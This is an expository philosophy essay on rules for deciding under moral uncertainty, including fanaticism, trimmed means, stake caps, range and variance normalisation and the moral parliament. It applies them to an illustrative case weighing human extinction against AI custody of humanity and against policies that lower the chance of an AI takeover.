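Someone who finds the total view's critical level of zero plausible is likely to give some credence to higher levels too. On each of these views, the thousandth extra life counts for as much as the first, which is the same feature that lets the total view outweigh its rivals. Greaves and Ord therefore conclude, more precisely, that the theory that prevails in large populations is usually a blend of all the critical-level views in which a person has some credence.

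The blend is easy to calculate. Suppose a person has credence q₁ in a view with level α₁ and q₂ in a view with level α₂. A population of n people at average well-being w then contributes

q₁ × (w − α₁) × n + q₂ × (w − α₂) × n = (q₁ + q₂) × (w − α) × n

where α is the average of the two levels, weighted by credence. In Greaves and Ord's example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a positive critical level have the same effect as 50% credence in a single view whose level is a fifth as high.

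Averaging leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion at this blended level. For any population, however large and happy, the method ranks some much larger population higher, even though all its members have lives only just better than α. This holds for anyone with any credence in the critical-level family. Greaves and Ord accept that many people will find this conclusion hard to believe. If most of a person's credence within the family is in the total view, α is close to zero, and the result is nearly the same as the original Repugnant Conclusion.

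For extinction risk and space settlement, they think it reasonable to suppose that future people would live well above the blended level, so the refinement changes little. They warn that mediocre lives could reverse the conclusion, and custody could easily consist of mediocre lives. Suppose that later lives under AI rule score 0.2, where a fully good life scores 1 and anything above 0 is worth living. A decision-maker splits their credence within the family evenly between levels of 0 and 0.5, so the blended level is 0.25. Each later life then counts as −0.05, even though the person living it has reason to be glad of it. The later generations are equivalent to 99.99 of today's size, so the family's value for custody is

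0.8 + 99.99 × (0.2 − 0.25) = −4.2

Custody still scores 0.8 under presentism. If the rest of the decision-maker's credence is in presentism, extinction ranks higher once credence in the whole family passes 16%. Just above that point, the decision-maker has about 8% credence in the total view, 8% in the view with the higher critical level and 84% in presentism. The total view and presentism both favour custody and together have 92% of the credence. Extinction still ranks higher because the critical-level view scores custody at −29.2, which outweighs the total view's 20.8 and presentism's 0.8 when weighted by credence.

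With this kind of custody, shifting takeovers from extinction to custody does more harm than good above the same 16% threshold, so the survival option is worse than doing nothing. The case for prevention hardly changes. Lives in flourishing are far above the blended level, so flourishing is still worth about 7,500 units to the family. Prevention wins once the family's credence passes about 0.41%.

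## The fanaticism objection and the repairs it suggests, since 2006

Under expected choiceworthiness, a regulator who is 98% sure that only living people matter may still have to rank everyone's death above bad custody. Critics call results like this fanatical, meaning that a very unlikely theory or outcome determines the choice because its claimed stakes are enormous. Jacob Ross described the problem for moral uncertainty in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006), but philosophers have never agreed on a name for it. Ross used "fanaticism" for finite stakes and "ultrafanaticism" for infinite ones. Makins (2025) notes in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that MacAskill and colleagues call the finite problem "swamping" and keep "fanaticism" for the infinite one.

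Infinite stakes raise a separate problem, because an option that is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another has an undefined expected choiceworthiness, and the rule gives no answer. Every value in the worked case is finite, so the rule always gives an answer there, and the dispute is about whether to accept it.

### Unlikely theories and unlikely outcomes

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives a simple example of an unlikely theory determining an agent's choice. The agent has 99.999% credence in a moderate theory, on which one option is worth 10 and another is worth 5. The other 0.001% is in a theory on which the first option is worth 5 and the second a million. Weighted by credence, the options average about 10 and 15, so the agent must choose the second, even though it is almost certainly worse.

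An unlikely outcome can have the same effect on someone with no moral doubts. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Greaves and Ord adapt from Nick Bostrom, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for her wallet. He claims to have secret powers and promises her any finite reward she names. She thinks he is almost certainly lying. But as long as she gives his story some probability, a large enough reward gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value.

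A foundation that was certain of the total view could face a similar problem. Suppose someone asks it to fund a scheme with a one-in-a-trillion chance of adding a quadrillion generations to human history. In the units of the worked case, the expected gain is 1,000, about ten times the gain from prevention. The foundation is already certain of its moral theory, so a better rule for moral uncertainty would not protect it.

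Ignoring very improbable outcomes would protect the foundation but not help the regulator. In the outright choice, custody and extinction are each certain once chosen, and only the moral theory is in doubt. In the policy choice, each starts with at least a 10% probability. A rule that ignored one-in-a-million outcomes would still count a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of a takeover, because the takeover itself is likely enough to matter. The worked case therefore mainly tests fanaticism about theories.

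### Insurance or a mugging

Greaves and Ord deny that acting on a 1% credence in the total view is like paying Pascal's mugger. People insure their homes even though the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%, and nobody thinks them fanatical. Averaging gives sensible advice when probabilities are low but not absurdly low, so a repair designed for Pascal's mugging should not change its advice about insurance.

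For contrast, Greaves and Ord imagine a theory on which setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good. Someone more than 99.9999% sure that it is extremely bad should not do it, however good it is on that theory. The cat-burning theory deserves far less than 0.0001% credence, whereas they would give the total view's family 1%. The total view's conclusion about extinction is also not repugnant, unlike the conclusion about cats. Greaves and Ord think that it overrides at most a mild preference on other theories, and that most people already consider human extinction very bad.

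In the worked case, that preference is less mild. Choosing prevention over survival loses 0.074 units on presentism, equivalent to the remaining lives of about 590 million people and 74 times the sacrifice in Greaves and Ord's own example. But someone with 1% credence in the total view expects to gain about 13 times as much as they give up, and someone with 5% credence expects to gain about 67 times as much. The charge of fanaticism is therefore weak in the policy choice unless credence in the total view is tiny.

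Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with what they call the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion, the version of the Repugnant Conclusion that averaging implies at the blended critical level. Even a tiny credence in the critical-level family produces it, so they accept that it may be much closer to Pascal's mugging than to insurance.

For example, suppose an AI kept humanity in custody for more than 21 million generations of today's size, with each later life only a hundredth as good as a fully good one. Someone with a one-in-a-million credence in the total view, and the rest in presentism, would have to rank this custody above flourishing.

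They partly defend the averaged ranking. Theories that rank a smaller, happier population first usually do so by a modest margin, whereas on the total view the larger population can be better by any amount, so the averaged ranking could be right even if the Repugnant Conclusion is false. They accept that the result is a reason to modify averaging where credences are extremely low and stakes extremely high, but they expect such a narrow change to leave their results on extinction risk intact. Rejecting averaging altogether because of those results also "does not seem unreasonable" to them, and they have not argued against it.

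### The charge of timidity

At some point, a narrow repair has to stop large stakes from outweighing small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this always has a drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for a number of years with 50,001 digits, but it has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working.

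Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only a thousandth, so each looks worth making. Together they exchange a certain year for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for valuing risky prospects must have one of three unwelcome properties:

- Reckless theories recommend giving up any sure payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
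- Timid theories sometimes permit turning down an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- Non-transitive theories allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The term "reckless" builds on Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, and some other writers use "fanatical" to mean almost the same thing. A theory that avoids fanaticism in this sense and keeps its rankings transitive must therefore be timid.

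Timidity has odd consequences. A timid theory might rank a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. But the first option can be changed in steps. Each step multiplies the number of people saved by ten in 99% of the cases where the rescue succeeds, and saves one person fewer in the other 1%. Every step looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 steps, nobody is saved in that 1% of cases, and the option has become a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. Anyone who accepts every step has to prefer the last option to the first, which contradicts the timid theory.

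An upper limit on the value of good lives would create another problem. Happy lives in remote galaxies long ago might have brought the total close to the limit, and helping people out of extreme poverty today would then be worth almost nothing.

Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse recklessness either. Given a few weak assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. They imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and could build an extremely good but finite utopia. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite payoffs instead. They would continue even as they grew ever more certain that the research would fail.

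They also show that anyone who handles moral uncertainty with expected utility theory, and has any credence in a reckless theory, must be reckless too. The total view is reckless about creating good lives when combined with expected value theory. So being 99% sure of presentism doesn't prevent a regulator who uses expected utility theory in this way from being reckless.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post inspired by Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people did without formal decision theory for almost all of history and can set it aside when it leads to paradox or bad results. On this view, the regulator could refuse to rank extinction above bad custody. But a public body would need to explain why it stopped calculating at that point, since the credence involved is higher than the chance of claiming on home insurance.

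### Floors, medians and trimmed means

The simplest repair is a credence floor, which excludes any theory with credence below a set level. With a floor of 1%, someone with 0.5% credence in the total view would follow presentism and choose survival, whereas plain averaging leads to prevention. The floor changes nothing for someone with 5% credence in the total view. Prevention still scores highest, at 4.99, compared with 4.26 for the mixed option and 0.33 for survival, and extinction still scores 1.7 units above bad custody.

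A 1% floor never changes the ranking of bad custody and extinction, because averaging ranks extinction higher only when credence in the total view is above 1.6%. To change the regulator's verdict, a floor would have to exclude a theory with 2% credence, and by Greaves and Ord's standard an honest inquirer should take such a theory seriously.

Like My Favourite Theory, floors depend on how one counts theories. Ten critical-level views with 0.9% credence each would all fall below the floor, although their combined credence is 9%. Baker reports a related objection to rules that round small probabilities down to zero. Such a rule treats a lottery that almost certainly wins a penny, but carries a tiny chance of doom, as a guaranteed penny.

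Another approach would ignore only theories that the decision-maker knows to be false. Baker doubts that this excludes enough theories. The passer-by may well know that the mugger is lying, but nobody knows that every high-stakes moral theory is false. The total view, for example, might be true.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes two repairs for machines that must act on several moral theories. Its example is a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. Under a version of utilitarianism, held with 99% credence, entering the left room is worth −1 and entering the right −2. Under a version of deontology, an ethics of duties, the left is worth −10,000 and the right −1,000. The averages, weighted by credence,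 are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room because of a theory with 1% credence.

They call a rule fanatical at level k if, for any starting set of theories and options, one can add theories with a combined credence of at most k that dictate the ranking. This means that the full set of theories produces the same ranking as the added theories alone, and a different ranking from the original theories alone. Averaging is fanatical at every level, however low.

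Their rule, Highest Median, is fanatical at none. For each option, it orders the theories from lowest evaluation to highest and takes the middle value, with at most half the credence on either side. It then selects the option with the highest middle value. In the robot's case, those values are −1 and −2, so the robot enters the left room.

At 20% credence in the total view, Highest Median takes every value in the worked case from presentism. It selects survival (0.08) over the mixed option (0.069) and prevention (0.006), and it ranks bad custody (0.8) above extinction (0). The results would be the same at 49%. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that if one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect on their rule's ranking, whatever the stakes. With only two theories, the rule is therefore almost identical to My Favourite Theory. It is also timid about credence, because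 no increase in the total view's stakes could make up for a fall in its credence from 50.1% to 49.9%.

Highest Median can do better with three theories. Under the earlier split of 40% credence in the total view, 45% in presentism and 15% in a view that counts ten generations, the middle values all come from the ten-generation view. That view ranks the mixed option first, so Highest Median selects that option, while averaging would select prevention.

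To use the k-trimmed mean, the decision-maker chooses a number k, from 0 up to but not including 0.5. For each option, the rule sorts the theories by how highly they rate it. It removes whole theories, starting with the lowest rating, for as long as their combined credence is no more than k. It then does the same from the highest rating down and averages the rest. When k is 0, this is ordinary averaging, and as k approaches 0.5, it becomes the median. Szabo and colleagues prove that the rule isn't fanatical at level k or below, but is at every level above it.

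With two theories, the outcome depends only on whether k is at least as large as the credence in the less likely one. At 20% credence in the total view, the rule removes nothing if k is 0.19, so it selects prevention and ranks extinction above bad custody. If k is 0.20, the rule removes the total view, which reverses both verdicts. The table compares the rules at three levels of credence.

| Credence in the total view | Averaging | 1% floor | Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | Highest Median |
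|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Prevention; custody | Survival; custody | Survival; custody | Survival; custody |
| 5% | Prevention; extinction | Prevention; extinction | Survival; custody | Survival; custody |
| 20% | Prevention; extinction | Prevention; extinction | Prevention; extinction | Survival; custody |

In each cell, the first word is the chosen policy and the second is whichever of bad custody and extinction ranks higher.

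Trimming is more useful when unlikely theories strongly favour opposite outcomes. Suppose a decision-maker considering the mediocre custody, in which later lives score 0.2, has 9% credence in the total view, 9% in a critical-level view with a level of 0.5 and 82% in presentism. Averaging ranks extinction slightly above this custody, although 91% of the credence is in theories that favour custody. With k at 0.1, trimming removes the total view's 20.8 from the top and the critical-level view's −29.2 from the bottom, which leaves presentism's 0.8 and ranks custody above extinction.

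Szabo and colleagues favour a moderate k as a compromise between credence and stakes, but leave the details to future work. A regulator with 20% credence in the total view still has no answer, because the decision depends entirely on k.

### Capping the stakes

A cap would keep every theory in the calculation but limit how much value any of them can assign. One could try to justify the cap by arguing that every serious moral theory has an upper limit on value. Baker replies that the total view plainly has no such limit, since each extra good life adds as much value as the last. A version with a limit is a different theory, and anyone with credence in the unlimited version still has to account for that version.

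The cap could instead express the decision-maker's own aversion to risk. Baker considers the formula

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x ÷ 100)

where x is an option's choiceworthiness. For small values, U is almost equal to x, but it levels off as it approaches 100 or −100. In Baker's bare example, the fanatical theory's million becomes 100, and the averages change to 9.97 for the first option and about 5 for the second. The moderate theory now prevails.

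This formula changes little when applied to the gains in the worked case. The threshold for prevention rises from 0.39% credence in the total view to about 0.8%, and the threshold for ranking extinction above bad custody rises from 1.6% to about 1.7%. The regulator with 2% credence would still have to rank extinction first.

Keeping bad custody ranked above extinction at 2% credence requires a much lower cap. No theory could rate an outcome as more than about 39 units better or worse than extinction. On the total view, good custody is worth 50.8 units and flourishing 10,000, so the cap would reduce both to 39. The total view would then give no reason to prefer a long future under human control to one under AI rule. Prevention would gain only 0.2 units on that view, while survival would gain 3.9, so even someone certain of the total view would have to choose survival.

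Baker raises the same kind of objection with two high-stakes theories. One has 49% credence and favors the first option by 100,000, while the other has 51% credence and favors the second option by 10,000. The formula turns both differences into 100, so the second option ranks higher, even though the theory favoring it is only slightly more likely and has a tenth as much at stake.

Capping only how bad an outcome can be would avoid the problem with custody and flourishing. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this cap, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

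Baker also asks why someone who is uncertain about morality should be certain about the cap. If they have some credence in plain averaging and some in capped averaging, and they average over the two rules as well, plain averaging can bring the enormous stakes back in. Baker mentions one possible reply, that people should follow the correct decision rule even if they don't know which it is, but this is little help to a regulator who doesn't know either.

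An advocate of averaging could accept fanaticism. Baker thinks research into high-stakes moral theories would then become a top priority, and that the search for ever larger stakes would lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. Baker counts this against averaging, since My Favourite Theory and the moral parliament don't depend on expected values in the same way.

Makins would have the decision-maker average how much they would want an option if each theory were true, rather than the value each theory gives it. Makins argues that pursuing one's goals rationally doesn't require caring about morality to any particular degree. Someone can therefore suppose that a high-stakes theory is true without wanting what it recommends in proportion to the stakes.

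The regulator could then rank bad custody above extinction if, supposing the total view were true, they would prefer extinction by less than about 39 units. The limit is the same as before, but it now comes from the regulator's own desires. Someone who wanted only to do what is right, and cared exactly as much as each theory required, would again prefer extinction by 49.2 units under the total view and reach the original verdict. Makins finds swamping less troubling in such a case, because the person really has those extreme desires. The proposal is harder to apply to a legislature or a company board, whose members may have very different desires and are supposed to decide for other people.

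### When extinction outranks custody

The fanaticism objection does not apply to a choice between good custody and extinction, because the total view and presentism agree about that choice. The objection is strongest when custody is bad and a 2% credence in the total view is enough to rank everyone's death above their survival.

This case differs from a mugging because a credence of 2% is not absurdly low. It also differs from insurance, where the recommendation overrides only a mild preference. Here the recommendation gives up everything that is at stake according to presentism, which has the other 98% of the credence.

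A small shift in credence can also reverse the verdict. MacAskill and colleagues call one theory an amplification of another if it ranks options the same way but has higher stakes. If the regulator moves 0.1% of their credence from ordinary presentism to a version on which everything matters a thousand times as much, custody's score rises by about 0.8 units, from −0.2 to 0.6, and custody ranks above extinction again. Prevention still ranks first in the policy choice. An equally small credence in an amplified total view would push custody far below extinction.

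Greaves and Ord follow Ross in suggesting very low credence in "hysterical" theories, those with inflated stakes. Baker thinks these theories are harder to dismiss, because a theory and its amplified version rank every option the same way, for the same reasons, and are equally simple, which leaves only raw intuition to choose between them. If Baker is right, averaging gives the regulator no stable answer about bad custody until they decide how much credence to give such theories.

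Anyone who rejects the verdict as fanatical still has to account for the misery of the later generations. Many people who see no moral reason to create happy lives think it wrong to create miserable ones. A regulator who agreed with them would have far more than 2% credence that the later generations' suffering matters, so could not dismiss extinction's higher ranking as the result of one improbable theory.

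## Giving each theory an equal say, 2000 to 2020

Credence floors, trimmed means and caps start with theories that share a scale and limit how far any one of them can dominate. Structural normalisation instead rescales the theories so that every theory's values have the same spread, and the decision-maker then averages them by credence as before. No theory counts for more merely because its numbers are larger. Structural normalisation uses only the pattern of a theory's values, so it also works for theories with no obvious common unit.

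The verdicts on the worked case are again new calculations from its illustrative numbers, and they depend heavily on which options set the scale.

### Matching the range or the variance

In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option in a situation as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. Philosophers now call this range normalisation:

R(A) = (CW(A) − CW(worst)) ÷ (CW(best) − CW(worst))

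Under this method, every theory's values run from 0 to 1. MacAskill and colleagues compare it to range voting, in which voters score each candidate between two fixed limits. Lockhart appealed to fair competition, as in an election, which counts every qualified voter equally no matter how strongly some feel.

Giving each theory an equal say is most clearly appealing when the theories have no common unit, because any unit a decision-maker picks will favour one of them. Suppose the decision-maker assumes that the average and total views place equal value on differences between one-person worlds. The total view then determines almost every real decision about population, because billions of people exist. If the two views are instead matched for worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every decision.

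The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that Lockhart's method was arbitrary. Why match the best and worst options, and not, say, the best option and the mean? Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reply that some methods spread influence more evenly than others. Sepielli's alternative gives more weight to a theory on which a few options are terrible than to its mirror image, on which a few are excellent. They prefer to match the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean:

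V(A) = (CW(A) − mean CW) ÷ standard deviation of CW

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If a theory rates all options equally, both methods leave its values unchanged, because the formulas would otherwise divide by zero.

Their main case against matching the range involves Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that limits value to between ten billion lives of agony and ten billion happy lives. The other 1% is in an absolutist theory that divides nearly all options into permitted and forbidden. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

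Matching the variance shrinks the absolutist theory's range, because values at the two extremes have a large variance for their range. In an illustrative list of 1,000 options, absolutism puts half at the top of its scale and half at the bottom, while utilitarianism puts one at each end and 998 at the midpoint. Once the variances match, the utilitarian range is about 22 times as wide as the absolutist one.

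Two formal arguments also support equalizing the theories' variances. The first measures a theory's influence by its distance from complete indifference. With two options, a theory that values them at −4 and 1 is a point on a graph, and all the theories that rate the options equally lie on a diagonal line. The distance from the point to the line is proportional to the theory's standard deviation, so equal distances require equal variances. The second argument starts from complete uncertainty about how credence will be divided. It requires that a tiny rise in credence in any theory improve the expected result, as that theory measures it, by the same amount, which happens only if the variances are equal.

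Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' conclusion is tentative because slightly different assumptions in the first argument support range normalisation. Variance normalisation is the only method they can derive from reasonable assumptions in both arguments. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about joint work with the same three philosophers, expresses less confidence and describes the search for a principled method as having failed "in a certain sense".

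### Scaling by the options on offer

A narrow scale uses only the options in the decision at hand. With two options, range normalisation scores the better one 1 and the other 0 under every theory that doesn't rank them equally. This amounts to a vote weighted by credence, and variance normalisation gives the same ranking. In the outright choice, bad custody therefore loses to extinction only if the total view has more than 50% credence. The regulator who is 98% sure of presentism no longer has to rank everyone's death above survival.

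The policy choice has a middle option, so the sizes of the gaps matter again. On the total view, survival is worst, with a gain of 5.08, and prevention is best at 99.75. The mixed option gains 83.86, so its score is

(83.86 − 5.08) ÷ (99.75 − 5.08) = 0.832

On presentism, prevention is worst at 0.006 and survival is best at 0.08. The mixed option gains 0.0688 before rounding, which gives

(0.0688 − 0.006) ÷ (0.08 − 0.006) = 0.849

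| Option | Total view | Presentism | Average at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 0.832 | 0.849 | 0.84 |
| Survival | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

If q is the credence in the total view, prevention scores q, survival scores 1 − q and the mixed option scores 0.832q + 0.849(1 − q). Survival scores highest when q is below about 15%, the mixed option when q is between about 15% and 83%, and prevention when q is above about 83%. Variance normalisation gives almost the same thresholds, because the two theories assign nearly the same values with prevention and survival swapped.

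Unlike the Borda rule and plain averaging, this method recommends the mixed option for most credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) show in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that bargaining also tends to favour compromise.

### Scaling by the possible outcomes

A wide scale, which these authors call "broad", includes options beyond those on offer. The simplest version in the worked case uses the three outcomes of extinction, custody and flourishing. With good custody, the total view's values run from 0 to 10,000 and presentism's from 0 to 1. Range normalisation therefore divides the total view's gains by 10,000 and leaves presentism's unchanged.

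| Option | Total view, rescaled | Presentism | Average at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.0100 | 0.0060 | 0.0080 |
| Mixed | 0.0084 | 0.0688 | 0.0386 |
| Survival | 0.0005 | 0.0800 | 0.0403 |

Survival now ranks first at equal credence and stays first until credence in the total view reaches about 59%. The mixed option ranks first from there to about 98%, and prevention ranks first above that.

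The outright choice moves even further. With bad custody, the total view's values run from −49.2 to 10,000, so the gap between custody and extinction is about 0.5% of the range. On presentism, the gap is 80% of the range. Extinction ranks higher only if

q × 0.0049 > (1 − q) × 0.8

which requires a credence in the total view of about 99.4%.

Flourishing causes the shift, even though it isn't an option in the outright choice. On the total view, a long future under human control is so valuable that matching the theories' ranges makes every other difference tiny. The lives of 800 billion miserable people come to half a percent of the scale. Flourishing doesn't have this effect under presentism, because it is worth only slightly more than custody to people now alive. A longer flourishing therefore reduces the total view's influence on any choice between the other outcomes, whereas under plain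 averaging the length of the future gave that view its power.

| Method | Mixed option wins | Extinction ranks above bad custody |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.014% to 0.39% | Above 1.6% |
| Range, options on offer | 15% to 83% | Above 50% |
| Range, three outcomes | 59% to 98% | Above 99.4% |

All the percentages are credences in the total view. Each scale sets a different exchange rate between presentist and total-view units, though the theories themselves stay the same. A presentist unit counts for about 61 total-view units when the scale uses only custody and extinction, about 1,280 when it uses the three policies, and 10,000 when it uses the three outcomes with good custody.

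### Adding and removing options

Narrow scales also change whenever the list of options does, so removing the lowest-scoring option can reverse the order of the others. Suppose a regulator with 30% credence in the total view chooses among the three policies. The mixed option scores 0.84, survival 0.70 and prevention 0.30. If prevention then proves impossible, survival scores 0.70 and the mixed option only 0.30.

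Adding a bad option can do the same. At equal credence, the mixed option wins easily until the options include an all-out race to build more capable AI, which raises the chance of a takeover by 20 percentage points. Both theories rank the race last, at −1,995 on the total view and −0.12 on presentism. Including it makes the total view's range 22 times as wide but presentism's less than three times as wide, so the total view's preference for the mixed option over survival shrinks far more than presentism's preference for survival. Survival then scores 0.977, the mixed option 0.968 and prevention 0.815. Survival also wins under variance normalisation once the race is added.

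MacAskill and colleagues recognise that their method can have this fault but doubt that it is serious. Voting theorists worry about it partly because voters can exploit it by misstating their preferences. Moral theories can't do that, and a decision-maker who misrepresents one deceives only herself. This reply works better for a person deliberating alone than for a regulator, whose staff may decide which policies reach the board. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the only normalisations that avoid the fault either let one theory determine every result or sometimes choose an option that is worse than another on every theory.

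One could avoid the problem by fixing a single wide scale for all decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour this because every narrow method can recommend A over B, B over C and then C over A in three separate choices. A narrow scale also can't reflect that a decision about lying may matter much more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian. Yet *Moral Uncertainty*, which shares two authors with their paper, tentatively prefers the narrow scale, partly because people can use it, whereas hardly anyone knows where a policy falls among all possible options.

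It is also unclear what "all possible options" would include. The total view has no best outcome, so its range has no upper end. Even with a finite list, adding an extreme outcome can change which policy wins. Suppose the wide scale also included a future spread across many planets, worth a million units on the total view and 1 on presentism. Survival would then win the policy choice until credence in the total view reached about 99.3%, even though none of the three policies makes that future any more likely than the worked case already assumes.

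Variance works for some theories that have no upper limit, provided that extreme values are rare enough. Measuring how rare they are requires a weight for every option. Without weights, describing an option more finely changes the result. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which four options are worth 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on another. Both theories have a variance of 54. If the last option is split into two equivalent ones, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence. Giving each new option half the original weight restores the balance.

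Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest weighting each set of options by the probability that the decision-maker would have assigned, before any evidence, to facing it. They admit that this would be hard to apply, but say that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not necessarily a procedure anyone can follow. Under this proposal, two regulators with the same moral credences could also disagree because they began with different expectations about the decisions they would face.

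Equalising the theories doesn't always stop a theory with low credence from deciding the result. Greaves and Ord find that this is considerably harder on structural scales but can still happen on some of them. They leave out the details, which depend on whether one matches range or variance, which options set the scale and how one weights them.

The worked case shows how this could happen in either direction. If the scale is based on the three outcomes, 1% credence in presentism is enough to rank bad custody above extinction. The opposite can happen if the scale is based mostly on everyday decisions. Suppose these decisions have a standard deviation of 0.01 units on both theories, and one option in a million gains or loses a further 100 units on the total view alone. Because such options are so rare, they raise the total view's standard deviation only to about 0.1. When the policy choice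 arises, prevention is then favored once credence in the total view reaches about 4%.

### Sepielli's case against equal say

Sepielli's deeper criticism is that people owe fairness only to other people, so accepting that a theory has less at stake can't be unfair to it. MacAskill and colleagues agree that equal say is a poor guide to how theories compare. They recommend matching variances only when there is no fact about which theory has more at stake.

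That condition excludes the worked case, since they consider theories like the total view and presentism comparable. They also argue against structural comparisons using their example of two utilitarian theories, one that counts only humans and one that also counts animals. In the example, an animal has half the value of a human on the second theory, and the possible worlds are an empty one, one with 100 humans, and one with 100 humans and 800 animals. These are naturally worth 0, 100 and 100 on the first theory and 0, 100 and 500 on the second. Matching the ranges reduces the value of the 100 humans to 20 on the second theory, although the theories disagree only about animals. The three-outcome scale similarly reduces the value of people now alive, who count for 10,000 times less on the total view than on presentism because the total view also counts their descendants.

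Another of their examples is Meursault, who starts with ordinary moral beliefs and reads more and more nihilist literature. He stops believing that art has value, then that other people's interests matter, and finally that his own happiness matters. Less seems to be at stake for him at each step. On a structural scale, however, whatever he still values has to become more important to make up for what he has stopped valuing, until he loses the last belief and all value vanishes at once.

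These arguments are strong reasons against using the method to measure how much the total view and presentism have at stake, but they don't rule out using it to limit fanaticism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open the possibility that theories have a true exchange rate but people should use a different one to make decisions, so that high-stakes theories don't have too much influence. A regulator who adopted the method for that reason would knowingly set aside the natural comparison, and would need to explain why a limit on the total view's influence should depend on which policies happen to be available.

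Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, tries to combine equal say with some sensitivity to stakes. Each theory has the same total, s, to distribute across the available options, and an option worth c(A) on that theory receives

C(A) = c(A) × s ÷ (sum of c over all options)

The gap between a theory's best and worst options can vary, because a theory can put nearly all of its total on one option or spread it evenly across them. When applied to the gains in the policy choice, the formula selects the mixed option if credence in the total view is between about 15% and 83%, as the narrow scales do.

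But the formula's result depends on where the zero is set. Those figures measure each policy's gain over doing nothing. Suppose instead that the chance of a takeover is 20% and each policy is valued by the whole expected future, about 8,000 units on the total view and 0.9 on presentism. The differences between the policies are the same, but the mixed option now wins between about 55% and 97%.

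## The moral parliament, since 2009

Structural normalisation rescales each theory's values so that all theories have equal influence. The moral parliament instead gives each theory a number of votes and lets imaginary delegates decide how to use them. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom (2009) sketched it in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, as a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gave a fuller account. Neither text discusses AI takeover, so the verdicts on custody, extinction and the three policies are again new calculations from the illustrative case.

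### How the parliament decides

Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. In a parliament of 100, someone with 30% credence in the total view and 70% in presentism would assign 30 delegates to the first and 70 to the second. Before voting, the delegates negotiate, and they can trade votes across motions, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option on each motion, and the decision-maker does what the parliament decides.

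Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates who agreed would have no reason to talk to the other 49. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each motion, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the decision-maker never has to act on an option that hardly anyone supported. Real politicians would soon notice, but the delegates are imaginary, so Bostrom can assume they don't.

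This false belief gives a minority something to trade. With 30 total-view delegates, the 70 presentists think they have a 30% chance of losing. They will make concessions to remove that risk, and the total-view delegates will give up their 30% chance of winning if the concessions are large enough. If the delegates expected a majority vote, those 30 votes would have no bargaining value.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the model with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also care about pigs, but not clams, and favour the linguine. Ten care about all animals and favour the curry. The other 20 think eating pork is always wrong but would accept either other dish. My Favourite Theory selects the pie and My Favourite Option selects the linguine. Newberry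 and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

But linguine looks at least as likely. It is the first choice of 30 delegates, acceptable to 20 more, and the second choice of the 40 who favour the pie. Those 40 like the curry least, and with only one dinner to decide, the ten delegates who care about clams have nothing to offer them. Newberry and Ord say that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict.

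The model avoids My Favourite Theory's problem of how to count theories. Presentists and necessitarians would vote the same way on the three policies, so it makes no difference whether they sit as one party or two. Newberry and Ord also describe the older rules as parliaments with unusual procedures. Under My Favourite Theory, the largest party has absolute power. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness, every delegate must score each option honestly and may not make deals.

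### A deal on policy

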